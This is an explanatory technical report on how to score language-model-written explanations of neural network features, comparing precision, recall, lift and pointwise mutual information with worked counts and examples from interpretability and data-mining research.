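# Scoring natural language explanations of model features against base rates

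## Setting up the test: what an explanation claims and the four counts that check it

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another model respond to. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into thousands of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Researchers try to work out what some of these numbers represent. Here, a *feature* is one such number, whose value varies with the input. A feature *fires* on a piece of text when its value exceeds a chosen threshold. An *explanation* is a short statement of what makes the feature fire, and a scoring rule measures how well that statement matches the firing.

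The oldest candidates for features are neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No short description fits such a *polysemantic* neuron. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a few active features out of a very long list. Its encoder multiplies the state by a learned matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature values. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the decoder adds these directions in proportion to the feature values to rebuild the original state. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the total amount of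 feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time.

These lists can contain millions of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Nobody can inspect that many by hand, so language models write the explanations.

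The first large attempt, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The procedure for SAE features is much the same. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) first recorded where each feature fired in 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they then gave a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens between markers and their firing strengths listed after each excerpt, and told it to describe the common pattern concisely. A typical explanation is "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence." They put the cost at $200 per million features.

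The weak point of this procedure is that the explaining model receives only text on which the feature fires. Forty excerpts about saffron are also about food, and they don't show whether the feature fires on text about bread. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, make the general point that firing examples show only what a feature does, not what it fails to do.

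Published explanations show that this worry is justified. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the best, all of which scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's scale. The neurons fired on only 64% of the test strings that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired.

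An explanation can also be accurate but uninformative. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found only 235 different labels. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". A score that cannot distinguish a vague accurate explanation from a specific one is of little use for choosing between explanations.

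### The claim under test

According to Huang and colleagues, an explanation claims that the neuron activates on "all and only" the strings that fit it. Let *E* be the explanation, *Q* the set of test inputs and *a*(*q*) the feature's value on input *q*. The claim is that for every *q* in *Q*, *a*(*q*) > 0 if and only if *q* belongs to the set of strings that *E* describes. This requires the feature to fire on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text, and an explanation can meet one of these conditions while failing the other.

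Paulo and colleagues adopt the same yes-or-no reading for SAE features. They argue that because such a feature is zero almost everywhere, knowing whether it fires captures most of its variation. That seems right for very sparse features, though the yes-or-no reading discards how strongly they fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared scoring rules on neurons with known meanings and found that rules that kept the graded values did somewhat better than rules that reduced them to yes or no. The yes-or-no version is still the place to start because its errors are easy to count.

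Oikarinen and colleagues also use two lists with an entry for every piece of text. The first marks whether the feature fires, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the second marks whether the text fits the explanation in the same way. They show that almost all the scores in 19 earlier studies, though they look different, are functions of two such lists, sometimes with graded entries instead of ones and zeros.

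### Choices that come before any counting

Both lists depend on decisions that published scores often mention only in an appendix.

The test starts with a body of text, which determines how often a feature fires and how often the concept in its explanation appears. Saffron is rare on the web at large and common on a recipe site, so the same explanation of the same feature can get different scores on the two. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never fired in 10 million tokens of one web collection, compared with 1% on another collection closer to the SAE's training data.

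The test text should also be separate from the text used to write the explanation, or an overfitted explanation can score too well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles to write explanations and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Separation does not help if both sets are missing the same cases. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in both sets, the explanation will probably omit the condition, and no count on the test set can reveal the omission.

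The next choice is the unit, the piece of text that counts as one case. Some researchers score single tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a target token together with up to 32 tokens before it. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) computes one feature value for a whole passage of 128 tokens and instructs the explaining model not to look for a trigger word. The worked example below counts *contexts*, passages of some tens of tokens, and a context counts as firing if the feature fires on any token in it. The choice of unit changes the numbers a good deal. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 can fire in as many as 32 of every 10,000 contexts of 32 tokens.

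The choice of firing threshold can change how accurate an explanation looks. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give the common convention for neurons, which is to count any value above zero as firing. Bricken and colleagues describe an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share of Arabic is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its value exceeds 5. "Arabic script" therefore looks like an almost flawless explanation with a high threshold, but only a good one with a threshold of zero.

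Templeton and colleagues saw the same fading in their Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They expect very weak values to mean little, because the strongest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour. That is a fair reason to set the threshold above zero, but it affects the share of fitting text on which the feature fires. Raising the threshold can lower that share but never raise it, because the amount of fitting text stays the same while the amount of firing text shrinks.

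Oikarinen and colleagues instead count a fixed top fraction of values as firing, for instance the top 5%. This suits neurons better than SAE features, because if a feature is zero on 99.9% of contexts, its top 5% consists mostly of zeros.

The test also needs a judge to decide whether a context fits, which can be a person, a set of existing labels, a program or a language model. Programs are the most reliable where they apply. For example, Bricken and colleagues could recognise Arabic script from its character codes. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce and sort test strings, checked the results by hand and found over 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes concerned spelling, so they switched to a program for it. Even two careful judges could fill in the second list differently when an explanation is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues decided that "years between 2000 and 2003"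 includes 2003, for example, but the wording leaves this open.

### The two-by-two table

With the choices made, every context falls into one of four cells.

| | Text fits the explanation | Text does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | *a* | *c* | *a* + *c* |
| **Feature does not fire** | *b* | *d* | *b* + *d* |
| **Total** | *a* + *b* | *c* + *d* | *N* |

Cells *a* and *d* are agreements. Cell *b* holds text that fits while the feature stays silent, which Huang and colleagues call a Type I error, and cell *c* holds text on which the feature fires although the explanation does not cover it, their Type II error. Four ratios follow:

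- The feature's base rate is (*a* + *c*) / *N*, the share of all contexts in which it fires.
- The explanation's base rate is (*a* + *b*) / *N*, the share of all contexts that fit it.
- Precision is *a* / (*a* + *b*): of the contexts that fit, the share in which the feature fires.
- Recall is *a* / (*a* + *c*): of the contexts in which the feature fires, the share that fit.

The invented example used from here on has a feature that fires in 1,000 of 1,000,000 contexts, a base rate of 0.001. That rate is fairly high, since Paulo and colleagues report that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of their text. A judge that makes no mistakes decides which contexts fit each of three explanations. BROAD is "text about food" and fits 100,000 contexts, including all 1,000 firing contexts. RIGHT is "mentions of saffron" and fits 1,100, of which 900 are firing contexts. NARROW is "saffron in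 a paella recipe" and fits 10, all of them firing.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Explanation's base rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROAD | 1,000 | 99,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| RIGHT | 900 | 200 | 100 | 998,800 | 0.0011 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| NARROW | 10 | 0 | 990 | 999,000 | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Ranking these explanations by recall alone selects BROAD, because the recall formula leaves out the 99,000 food contexts where the feature does not fire. The explanation "text written in words" would score just as well. Ranking by precision alone selects NARROW, because the precision formula leaves out the 990 firing contexts that NARROW misses. RIGHT ranks first on neither measure, although it is clearly the explanation a researcher would want.

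Oikarinen and colleagues reach the same result with six pictures of animals and a neuron that fires on pets. "Animal" has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" has the same precision as "pet". They then tested 18 scoring rules for these two biases. BROAD's advantage on recall comes from fitting a tenth of all text, and lift corrects for that by dividing recall by the explanation's base rate.

Recall has remained popular largely because it requires judging only the 1,000 contexts where the feature fires. To measure precision, someone has to find all the contexts that fit the explanation among the full million. Oikarinen and colleagues cite the cost of this search as a main reason why studies with paid human raters have measured only recall.

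### The same words for different quantities

Papers differ in what they mean by "precision" and "recall". The definitions above follow Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues in treating the feature's firing as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. One can equally treat the feature as a detector for the concept and the judge's verdict as the truth, which swaps the two terms. A 2015 study of image models by Zhou and colleagues did this, so it uses "precision" for the share of strongly activating images that fit the description, which this report calls recall.

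"Specificity" and "sensitivity" are worse, because two groups of authors use them in incompatible ways.

| Where | Term | What it measures | Name here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | specificity | share of firing text that fits | recall |
| Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | sensitivity | share of fitting text on which the feature fires | precision |
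| Paulo and colleagues | sensitivity | share of firing text that fits | recall |
| Paulo and colleagues | specificity | share of non-firing text that does not fit, *d* / (*b* + *d*) | no separate name |
| Data mining | confidence of "firing implies fit" | share of firing text that fits | recall |
| Data mining | confidence of "fit implies firing" | share of fitting text on which the feature fires | precision |

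Specificity as Paulo and colleagues use it, which is also the usual sense in statistics, can be very misleading when features are rare. BROAD has a specificity of 900,000 / 999,000, or 0.90, even though its precision is only 0.01. It is safest to identify a metric by its denominator rather than its name.

### Too broad and too narrow

An explanation is *too broad* when it fits a lot of text on which the feature does not fire, which raises the count in cell *b* and lowers precision. It is *too narrow* when it leaves out much of the text on which the feature fires, which raises the count in cell *c* and lowers recall. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most failures in practice are one or the other, and they sort three familiar kinds of failure into these two groups.

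Missed context makes an explanation too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a more recent example, a feature publicly labeled as web development instructions. Text that a model wrote from that label did not activate the feature at all. A better explanation named the programming language Dart and some of its code objects.

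A spurious shared trait has the same effect. The explaining model reports a trait that all the strongest examples share, but plenty of other text has that trait without making the feature fire. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which an earlier method had explained as third-person singular verbs. The label fits every example because "Hates" is such a verb, but the feature does not respond to those verbs in general.

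When a feature has several meanings, an explanation can be too narrow. For example, it may name only one of three unrelated topics that the feature fires on. In a milder case from Paulo and colleagues, an explanation generated from only the strongest examples described a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of firing strengths showed that the feature also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". But sampling from the whole range can also make an explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, it produced a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions and articles, while the strongest examples had made the pattern clear.

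One explanation can be wrong in both ways. Huang and colleagues list a neuron, explained as "days of the week", that did not fire on a sentence about Thursday but did fire on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. RIGHT also has both errors, on a small scale, with 200 contexts in cell *b* and 100 in cell *c*.

Explanations of SAE features seem to be too broad more often than too narrow. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an informal check in which language models turned explanations into search patterns. About half of the explanations were nearly perfect, and the rest tended to varying degrees towards high recall and low precision. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to grow as SAEs get larger and their features more specific. Neurons may be different. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, recall was lower than precision, as one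 would expect if many neurons have several meanings and each explanation covers only one.

Low precision, too, can come from the feature rather than the wording of its explanation. Tian and colleagues tested features without using explanations. They had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's firing examples and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Human raters found that the texts that failed to activate a feature resembled its real examples almost as closely as other real examples did. When a feature fires this inconsistently, any explanation a person could reasonably write for it will have limited precision.

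### What the counts leave out

All four cells record what goes into the model and whether the feature fires, but not how the feature affects the model's output. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would earn the same score in both cases.

Testing the effect requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the feature's value and watches the output. Templeton and colleagues forced their Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge, which agrees with the explanation. But when Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons with high-scoring explanations, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the explained concepts through to the model's answers. Conversely,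 Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. A low score for such a feature means only that nobody has described its inputs well.

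## Correcting for how common a description is: lift and pointwise mutual information

In the 1990s, data mining researchers encountered recall's bias towards broad descriptions while analyzing records of what shoppers buy together. Their corrections for it apply almost unchanged to explanations of model features.

### Rules about shopping baskets

An association rule has the form "customers who buy *X* also buy *Y*" and is derived from a set of baskets, each holding the items from one purchase. *A Probabilistic Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* (Hahsler, 2015) traces the two basic measures to a 1993 paper by Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami. *Support* is the share of all baskets that contain both *X* and *Y*. *Confidence* is the share of the baskets with *X* that also contain *Y*. A data miner sets a minimum for each and keeps the rules that meet both.

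A rule can have high support and confidence and still mislead. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein (1997), in *Beyond Market Baskets*, imagine a grocery store where 25% of baskets contain tea, 90% contain coffee and 20% contain both. The rule "tea implies coffee" has a support of 20% and a confidence of 20/25, or 80%. The confidence is high only because coffee is so common. Tea buyers are less likely to buy coffee than the average customer (90%) or customers who don't buy tea (70/75, or 93%).

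The tea and coffee example applies to explanations if contexts replace baskets, the feature firing replaces buying tea, and the text fitting the explanation replaces buying coffee. The confidence of "firing implies fit" is then the explanation's recall. Suppose the explanation "text in English" fits 90% of all contexts and 80% of those in which some feature fires. This feature fires at a lower rate on English text than on text in other languages, even though a recall of 0.8 would look respectable in a table of results.

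### From leverage to lift

Piatetsky-Shapiro had set out what a better measure should do in 1991. Freitas, in *On Rule Interestingness Measures*, restates his three conditions, which come to this for explanations:

- The score is zero when firing and fit are statistically independent, which means that *a* equals (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / *N*.
- The score rises with *a*, the number of contexts where the feature fires and the text fits, if nothing else changes.
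- The score falls when either the number of fitting contexts or the number of firing contexts grows, if nothing else changes.

Recall fails the first condition because the explanation "text written in words" gets a perfect score for any feature. It also fails the third, because loosening an explanation to fit another 50,000 contexts where the feature doesn't fire leaves its recall unchanged.

The simplest measure that meets all three conditions is the observed number of joint occurrences minus the number expected by chance, *a* − (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) / *N*. Dividing this by *N* gives *leverage*:

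leverage = P(fires and fits) − P(fires) × P(fits)

*Lift* compares the same two quantities by division:

lift = P(fires and fits) / (P(fires) × P(fits)) = *aN* / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*))

A lift of 1 means that firing and fit are unrelated, and a lift of 5 means that they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. The lift for tea and coffee is 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.9), or 0.89, so the two are negatively related, which was not apparent from confidence alone.

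Hahsler credits lift to Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1997), in *Dynamic itemset counting and implication rules for market basket data*, which appeared in the same conference proceedings as the paper with the tea and coffee example. Brin and Motwani co-wrote both papers, which called the measure "interest". The word "lift" came from advertising and predictive modelling, where an equivalent measure was already popular.

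The correction also made a difference on real data. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein searched census records of 30,370 people for rules about age and military service. Four rules met the minimums of 1% support and 50% confidence, including "many people who have served in the military are over 40" and "many people over 40 have never served in the military". Together, the four rules reveal very little about how age and service are related. Because lift alone does not show whether a departure from 1 could be due to chance, they also used a chi-squared test, which checks whether two things are independent. It showed a strong relationship, and the combination that contributed most was being a veteran and being over 40. Ranking the four rules by support would have put the rule for that combination last.

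### Lift and PMI for the three explanations

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of lift. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that lift has doubled. Taking the logarithm never changes a ranking, but it does turn the ratio into a difference:

PMI = log₂(recall) − log₂(explanation's base rate)

The first term penalises an explanation for the firing contexts it misses, and the second gives it credit for fitting little text.

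| | Recall | Explanation's base rate | Lift | log₂(recall) | −log₂(base rate) | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROAD | 1.00 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| RIGHT | 0.90 | 0.0011 | 818 | −0.15 | 9.83 | 9.68 |
| NARROW | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | −6.64 | 16.61 | 9.97 |

The correction works as intended on generic explanations. BROAD drops from first place to last, and RIGHT has about 82 times its lift. "Text written in words" would get a lift of 1 and a PMI of zero.

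PMI does not rank RIGHT first, though. NARROW misses 99% of the firing contexts, which lowers its score by 6.64 bits, but its rarity adds 16.61 bits. This is rare-item bias, and removing it takes a further correction. Leverage would not have ranked RIGHT first either, because BROAD exceeds the chance expectation by 900 contexts and RIGHT by only 899.

### What dividing by a base rate changes

Lift can be written in two ways that use different base rates:

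lift = recall / explanation's base rate = precision / feature's base rate

For RIGHT, dividing recall by the explanation's base rate (0.90 / 0.0011) gives the same lift, 818, as dividing precision by the feature's base rate (0.818 / 0.001). Lift can rank explanations differently from recall because each explanation has its own base rate. The feature's base rate is the same for all its explanations, so for a single feature, lift and PMI rank explanations exactly as precision does. NARROW has the highest lift because its precision is 1.00, which gives a lift of 1,000, the maximum for this feature.

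Lift therefore doesn't help someone choose between explanations if they already have the precision of each one. It is more useful to someone who has measured only recall. They can estimate each explanation's base rate from a random sample of text and get the precision ranking without the full search. This works well for BROAD, since a random sample of 1,000 contexts would include about 100 that fit. The same sample would include only about one that fits RIGHT, so explanations that specific need much larger samples.

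The feature's base rate starts to matter when we compare the scores of different features. If a feature fires in half of all contexts, an unrelated explanation will have a precision of about 0.5. If it fires in one context in 1,000, the precision will be about 0.001. Dividing each precision by the feature's base rate gives both explanations a lift of about 1.

But the division creates a new problem, because the highest possible lift for a feature is 1 divided by its base rate. Perfect explanations would score 2 for the first feature and 1,000 for the second, so an average of lift over many features mostly reflects the rarest ones. Averaging PMI instead reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. For comparisons across features, it seems better to report each feature's precision and base rate side by side than to combine them into one number.

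Rescaling lift by its possible range undoes the correction for generic explanations. Hahsler lists a *standardized lift*, which rescales lift so that the lowest value the two base rates allow becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The highest value depends on the explanation's base rate, and for BROAD it is only 10. BROAD and NARROW both reach their highest possible lift and score 1.00, while RIGHT, the best of the three, scores 0.90.

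### Choosing descriptions by weighted PMI

The best-known uses of PMI for describing features come from computer vision. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes a description for each neuron in an image network. One neuron in the paper responds to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass with no animals nearby. The description "grass" would be true of every image that activates this neuron, but it would be too broad.

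MILAN represents a neuron by a set *E* of 15 images that activate it most strongly, with the active regions marked. It then looks for the description *d* with the highest PMI:

PMI(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person shown these regions would write *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would write *d* regardless of the neuron. For each of about 20,000 neurons, the researchers showed a set of images to three people and asked what the regions had in common. They estimated *p*(*d* | *E*) with an image captioning model trained on the answers, and *p*(*d*) with a small language model trained on the text of the answers.

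Plain PMI tended to produce clumsy sentences, because subtracting log *p*(*d*) discourages common words such as "the". The researchers therefore borrowed a weighted version from earlier work on image captions:

weighted PMI = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

Setting λ (lambda) to 0 gives ordinary captioning, which picks the most likely description, and setting it to 1 gives PMI. MILAN uses 0.2, a fairly light correction, and applies it only to 50 candidates that already have high probability under the captioning model. Both choices limit how far a rare description can rise in the ranking.

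The comparison with ordinary captioning is the most direct evidence that the correction helps. The researchers held out one network at a time, described its neurons both ways and measured how similar the results were to human descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts.

| Held-out network | Likelihood alone | Weighted PMI |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 |
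| AlexNet, trained on Places365 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, trained on Places365 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Weighted PMI did better on all four networks, by a modest 0.01 to 0.08. These scores measure agreement with people who saw only each neuron's strongest examples. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object to this kind of evaluation because such images may not represent the neuron's overall behaviour. A description could match the human one and still fit many images that don't activate the neuron. MILAN's descriptions were also sometimes too vague, and its creators list "similar color patterns" among the failures.

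Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, made the same complaint about MILAN, which had labelled a neuron for buses "vehicles". Their own method needs no human descriptions. It relies on CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and it chooses a label from a fixed list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The steps are as follows:

1. Collect the set *B* of images that activate the neuron most strongly, 28 in the basic version.
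2. For each image, turn CLIP's match scores into probabilities over all the words on the list.
3. Multiply a word's probabilities across the images in *B*. The product, *p*(*t* | *B*), stands for the probability that all of them show the concept *t*.
4. Average that product over all the neurons in the layer to get *p*(*t*).
5. Choose the word with the highest log *p*(*t* | *B*) − λ log *p*(*t*), with λ at 0.6.

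The default version, SoftWPMI, replaces the fixed set of 28 images with graded membership. The top image belongs to the set with probability 0.998, the hundredth with probability 0.97, and images ranked below the hundredth do not count. SoftWPMI sets λ to 1, the full PMI correction.

Oikarinen and Weng tested these rules on neurons in the final layer of an image classifier, where the correct description of each neuron is its class name. On average across four collections of images, SoftWPMI picked the exact class name for 77% of neurons, compared with 61% for the basic version. A rule based on the rank order of the images, with no correction for common words, reached 68%, and plain cosine similarity reached 10%.

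These figures don't isolate the effect of the base rate correction, because SoftWPMI differs from the basic version in the number of images and the scaling of CLIP's scores as well as λ, and the comparison has no version with λ at 0. Oikarinen and Weng also chose the basic version's settings based on its results on the final layer of the same classifier. MILAN's comparison shows smaller effects but isolates the correction better.

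### Two meanings of an explanation's base rate

The formulas for MILAN and the saffron example look alike, but they subtract different base rates, which can differ greatly in value. The saffron example uses the share of text that fits the explanation, while MILAN uses the probability that someone would write those words as a description.

The description "text containing the letter e" fits nearly every English context, so its share of text and its lift for any feature are both close to 1. But hardly anyone would offer it as a description, so MILAN's *p*(*d*) would be tiny and the description would get almost no penalty for being common. It still wouldn't win in MILAN, because people shown the examples would hardly ever write it either.

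A description can also be common among labels but apply to little of the text. "Plural nouns" made up 14% of the expert labels that McCann examined. In an SAE with many features for code, a description of a single programming language could be just as common a label, even if very little of the text were in that language.

Wording affects only the second kind of base rate. "Text about food" and "text concerning edible substances" fit the same contexts, so they have the same share of text and the same lift. Suppose people write the first 100 times as often as the second, whether or not they are looking at food. In unweighted PMI, this factor appears in both *p*(*d* | *E*) and *p*(*d*) and cancels. With λ at 0.2, only a fifth of it cancels in log terms, so the awkward wording scores about 5.3 bits lower. This penalty helps produce readable labels but is unrelated to whether a label is correct.

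CLIP-Dissect's *p*(*t*) is closer to MILAN's than to a share of images, because it averages over neurons. A word that suits many neurons in the layer gets a large penalty, so its score could change if the layer contained other neurons.

For language models, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, tried PMI with the share of text. They took the sentences that most activated a unit, broke them into words, parts of words and phrases, and compared how often each piece appeared there and in all the training sentences. They dropped the measure because it always scored long phrases higher, even for units in early layers that cannot take in that much text at once. Long phrases are rare, so they have the same advantage as NARROW.

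The share of text that fits a description is the right base rate for scoring an explanation against a feature's firing, because the score should reflect how much other text the explanation would wrongly include. The probability of the description itself is more useful for choosing labels that distinguish one model's features from each other. A published "PMI score" may use either, and the two kinds of score are not comparable.

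### Enrichment against other text

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used the same correction to select features for a known topic, biology, from the tens of thousands in an SAE. Many of the features that fire on a biology textbook track punctuation or formatting and would fire on any textbook, so they compared the book with one on world history and one on geology. They shortlisted features that were well represented in the biology text, more characteristic of it than of the other two (*enrichment*), or concentrated in particular chapters.

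The description is now fixed and the features vary, which reverses the earlier result. All the features share the description's base rate, so lift ranks them exactly as recall does, by the fraction of their firing that falls in biology text. Enrichment depends heavily on the choice of contrast text. A feature for scientific writing in general shows little enrichment against a geology textbook, but it could look like a biology feature against a collection of novels.

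Winnicki and colleagues used the shortlist only as a first step, then checked each feature's description against passages from all three books. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows why that caution is justified. It ranked the features of a small Gemma model by how much more often they fired on samples of reasoning than on other text. Of the top 100, 96 responded to particular tokens to a statistically significant degree, and only four depended on context. A feature that fires on the word "therefore" would also fire more often on reasoning text, so "reasoning" would have a high lift as its explanation, even though "the word 'therefore'" would be a better one.

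Frequency can also distort the choice of words for an explanation. *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* argues that existing methods favour linguistic patterns over the concepts that a feature represents. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the paper's remedy as selecting the set of words with the highest mutual information with the feature, whereas an earlier method considered only how probable each word was given the feature. Mutual information averages PMI over all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, so a word's high probability given this feature adds little to the score if the word is probable for every feature.

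## Keeping rare descriptions from winning by accident

NARROW ("saffron in a paella recipe") had a higher lift than RIGHT, although it fits only 10 of the 1,000 contexts in which the feature fires. This happened because a description can reach the maximum possible lift while fitting almost none of those contexts.

### The ceiling on lift

Firing and fit can't occur together more often than the rarer of the two occurs at all. If they coincide as often as that allows, the smaller base rate cancels out of the formula for lift:

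highest possible lift = 1 / (larger of the two base rates)

The ceiling is 10 for BROAD, 909 for RIGHT and 1,000 for NARROW. When an explanation is rarer than the feature, the feature's base rate sets the ceiling. The explanation reaches that ceiling if the feature fires in every context the explanation fits, whether there are 500 such contexts or one.

Suppose someone proposes "a person riding a unicycle" for the saffron feature, an explanation we'll call LUCKY. It fits only one of the million contexts, and the rider in that context happens to be carrying a jar of saffron. LUCKY's lift is 1 × 1,000,000 / (1 × 1,000), or 1,000, the same as NARROW's.

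NARROW and LUCKY have the same score but different faults. NARROW describes a real association, and the feature will probably fire on the next paella recipe with saffron in it. LUCKY describes a coincidence, so the feature is unlikely to fire on the next mention of a unicycle. Some of the remedies below remove LUCKY but leave NARROW at the top.

Rarity also raises the scores of explanations that are well below the ceiling. In *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, Williams (2022) measures the strength of an association by its odds ratio and holds that ratio fixed. Here the ratio is the odds that the feature fires on text that fits the explanation, divided by the odds that it fires on other text. With an odds ratio of 16, PMI is 0.68 bits when the feature fires on half of all texts and the explanation fits half of them, 2.29 bits when both rates are 10%, and 3.96 bits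 when both are 0.1%.

Rewarding rarity makes sense when someone has named the two rare events in advance. Williams quotes the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who wrote in 1985 that if two events are rare enough, "even a single occurrence is significant". LUCKY's one context had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one where the feature fired. But that match is much weaker evidence if the unicycle was one of 10,000 descriptions that somebody tried.

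### The "rare item problem" is a different problem

Data miners use a very similar phrase, the "rare item problem", for nearly the opposite difficulty. Liu, Hsu and Ma (1999) illustrate it in *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* with a supermarket that wants to find rules about food processors and cooking pans, which sell rarely but at a good profit. If the minimum support is high, the search discards these items before examining any rule about them. If the minimum is low enough to keep them, at 0.5% of baskets, the search also returns rules such as "bread, cheese and milk imply beer", which mean little because everyone buys those things.

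The rare item problem is that a support threshold discards rare items. Rare-item bias is a different problem, in which lift and PMI rank rare items too high. Hahsler writes that lift "does not suffer from the rare item problem", and a reader who confuses the two could think that lift has neither. He also warns that rare items which occur together once or twice by chance can have enormous lift.

### Long phrases in a translation network

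Rare-item bias also explains why PMI always favoured long phrases when Na and colleagues matched phrases to network units. They attribute this preference to a weakness documented in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* (Role and Nadif, 2011), which found that PMI, used to measure how closely two words are related, scores pairs with a rare word too highly.

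The procedure for generating candidates made the problem worse than necessary. Every candidate came from one of the ten sentences that activated the unit most, and the grammatical parser that split these sentences up also returned each one whole. If one of these sentences appeared only once in the training data, its only occurrence was in the top ten, so it got the maximum score even though it didn't show what the unit responds to. A language model that writes explanations from activating examples can cause a similar problem by describing one example in too much detail.

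Two other measures failed because they also favoured long phrases. One averaged the unit's activation over all sentences containing the phrase. The other deleted the phrase from a sentence and recorded how far the activation fell. Deleting "hit the ball" also deletes "hit", so the longer phrase tended to cause the larger drop.

The measure they kept is the network's activation on text made by repeating a candidate until it fills a sentence of average length, so it involves no counting. With this measure, the earliest layers matched more words and parts of words and fewer phrases, as expected of layers that take in only a few characters at a time. But the method needs a literal string to repeat, and most explanations are descriptions such as "text about food", so for those the bias has to be dealt with in the counts.

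### Grocery baskets with the associations removed

In data mining, *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* (Hahsler and Hornik, 2007) directly measures how much of a high lift can be noise. Hahsler and Hornik took a month of sales from a grocery shop, with 9,835 baskets and 169 categories of goods. They then simulated a month in which each category appeared in baskets about as often as in the real data but independently of the others, so any rule found in the simulated month is false.

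Confidence was somewhat higher in the real data (median 0.014 against 0.009). But in both months it rose with the frequency of the item on the right-hand side of the rule, a bias that favours BROAD, and this effect dominated the measure in the real data.

Lift had the opposite fault, because its most extreme values came from pairs of very rare items that had appeared together in one basket. A minimum support of 0.1% removed those pairs, but 50 rules in the simulated month still had a lift above 2. The rules with the highest lift also had support just above the threshold, wherever it was set, so a small change in the threshold would put different rules at the top.

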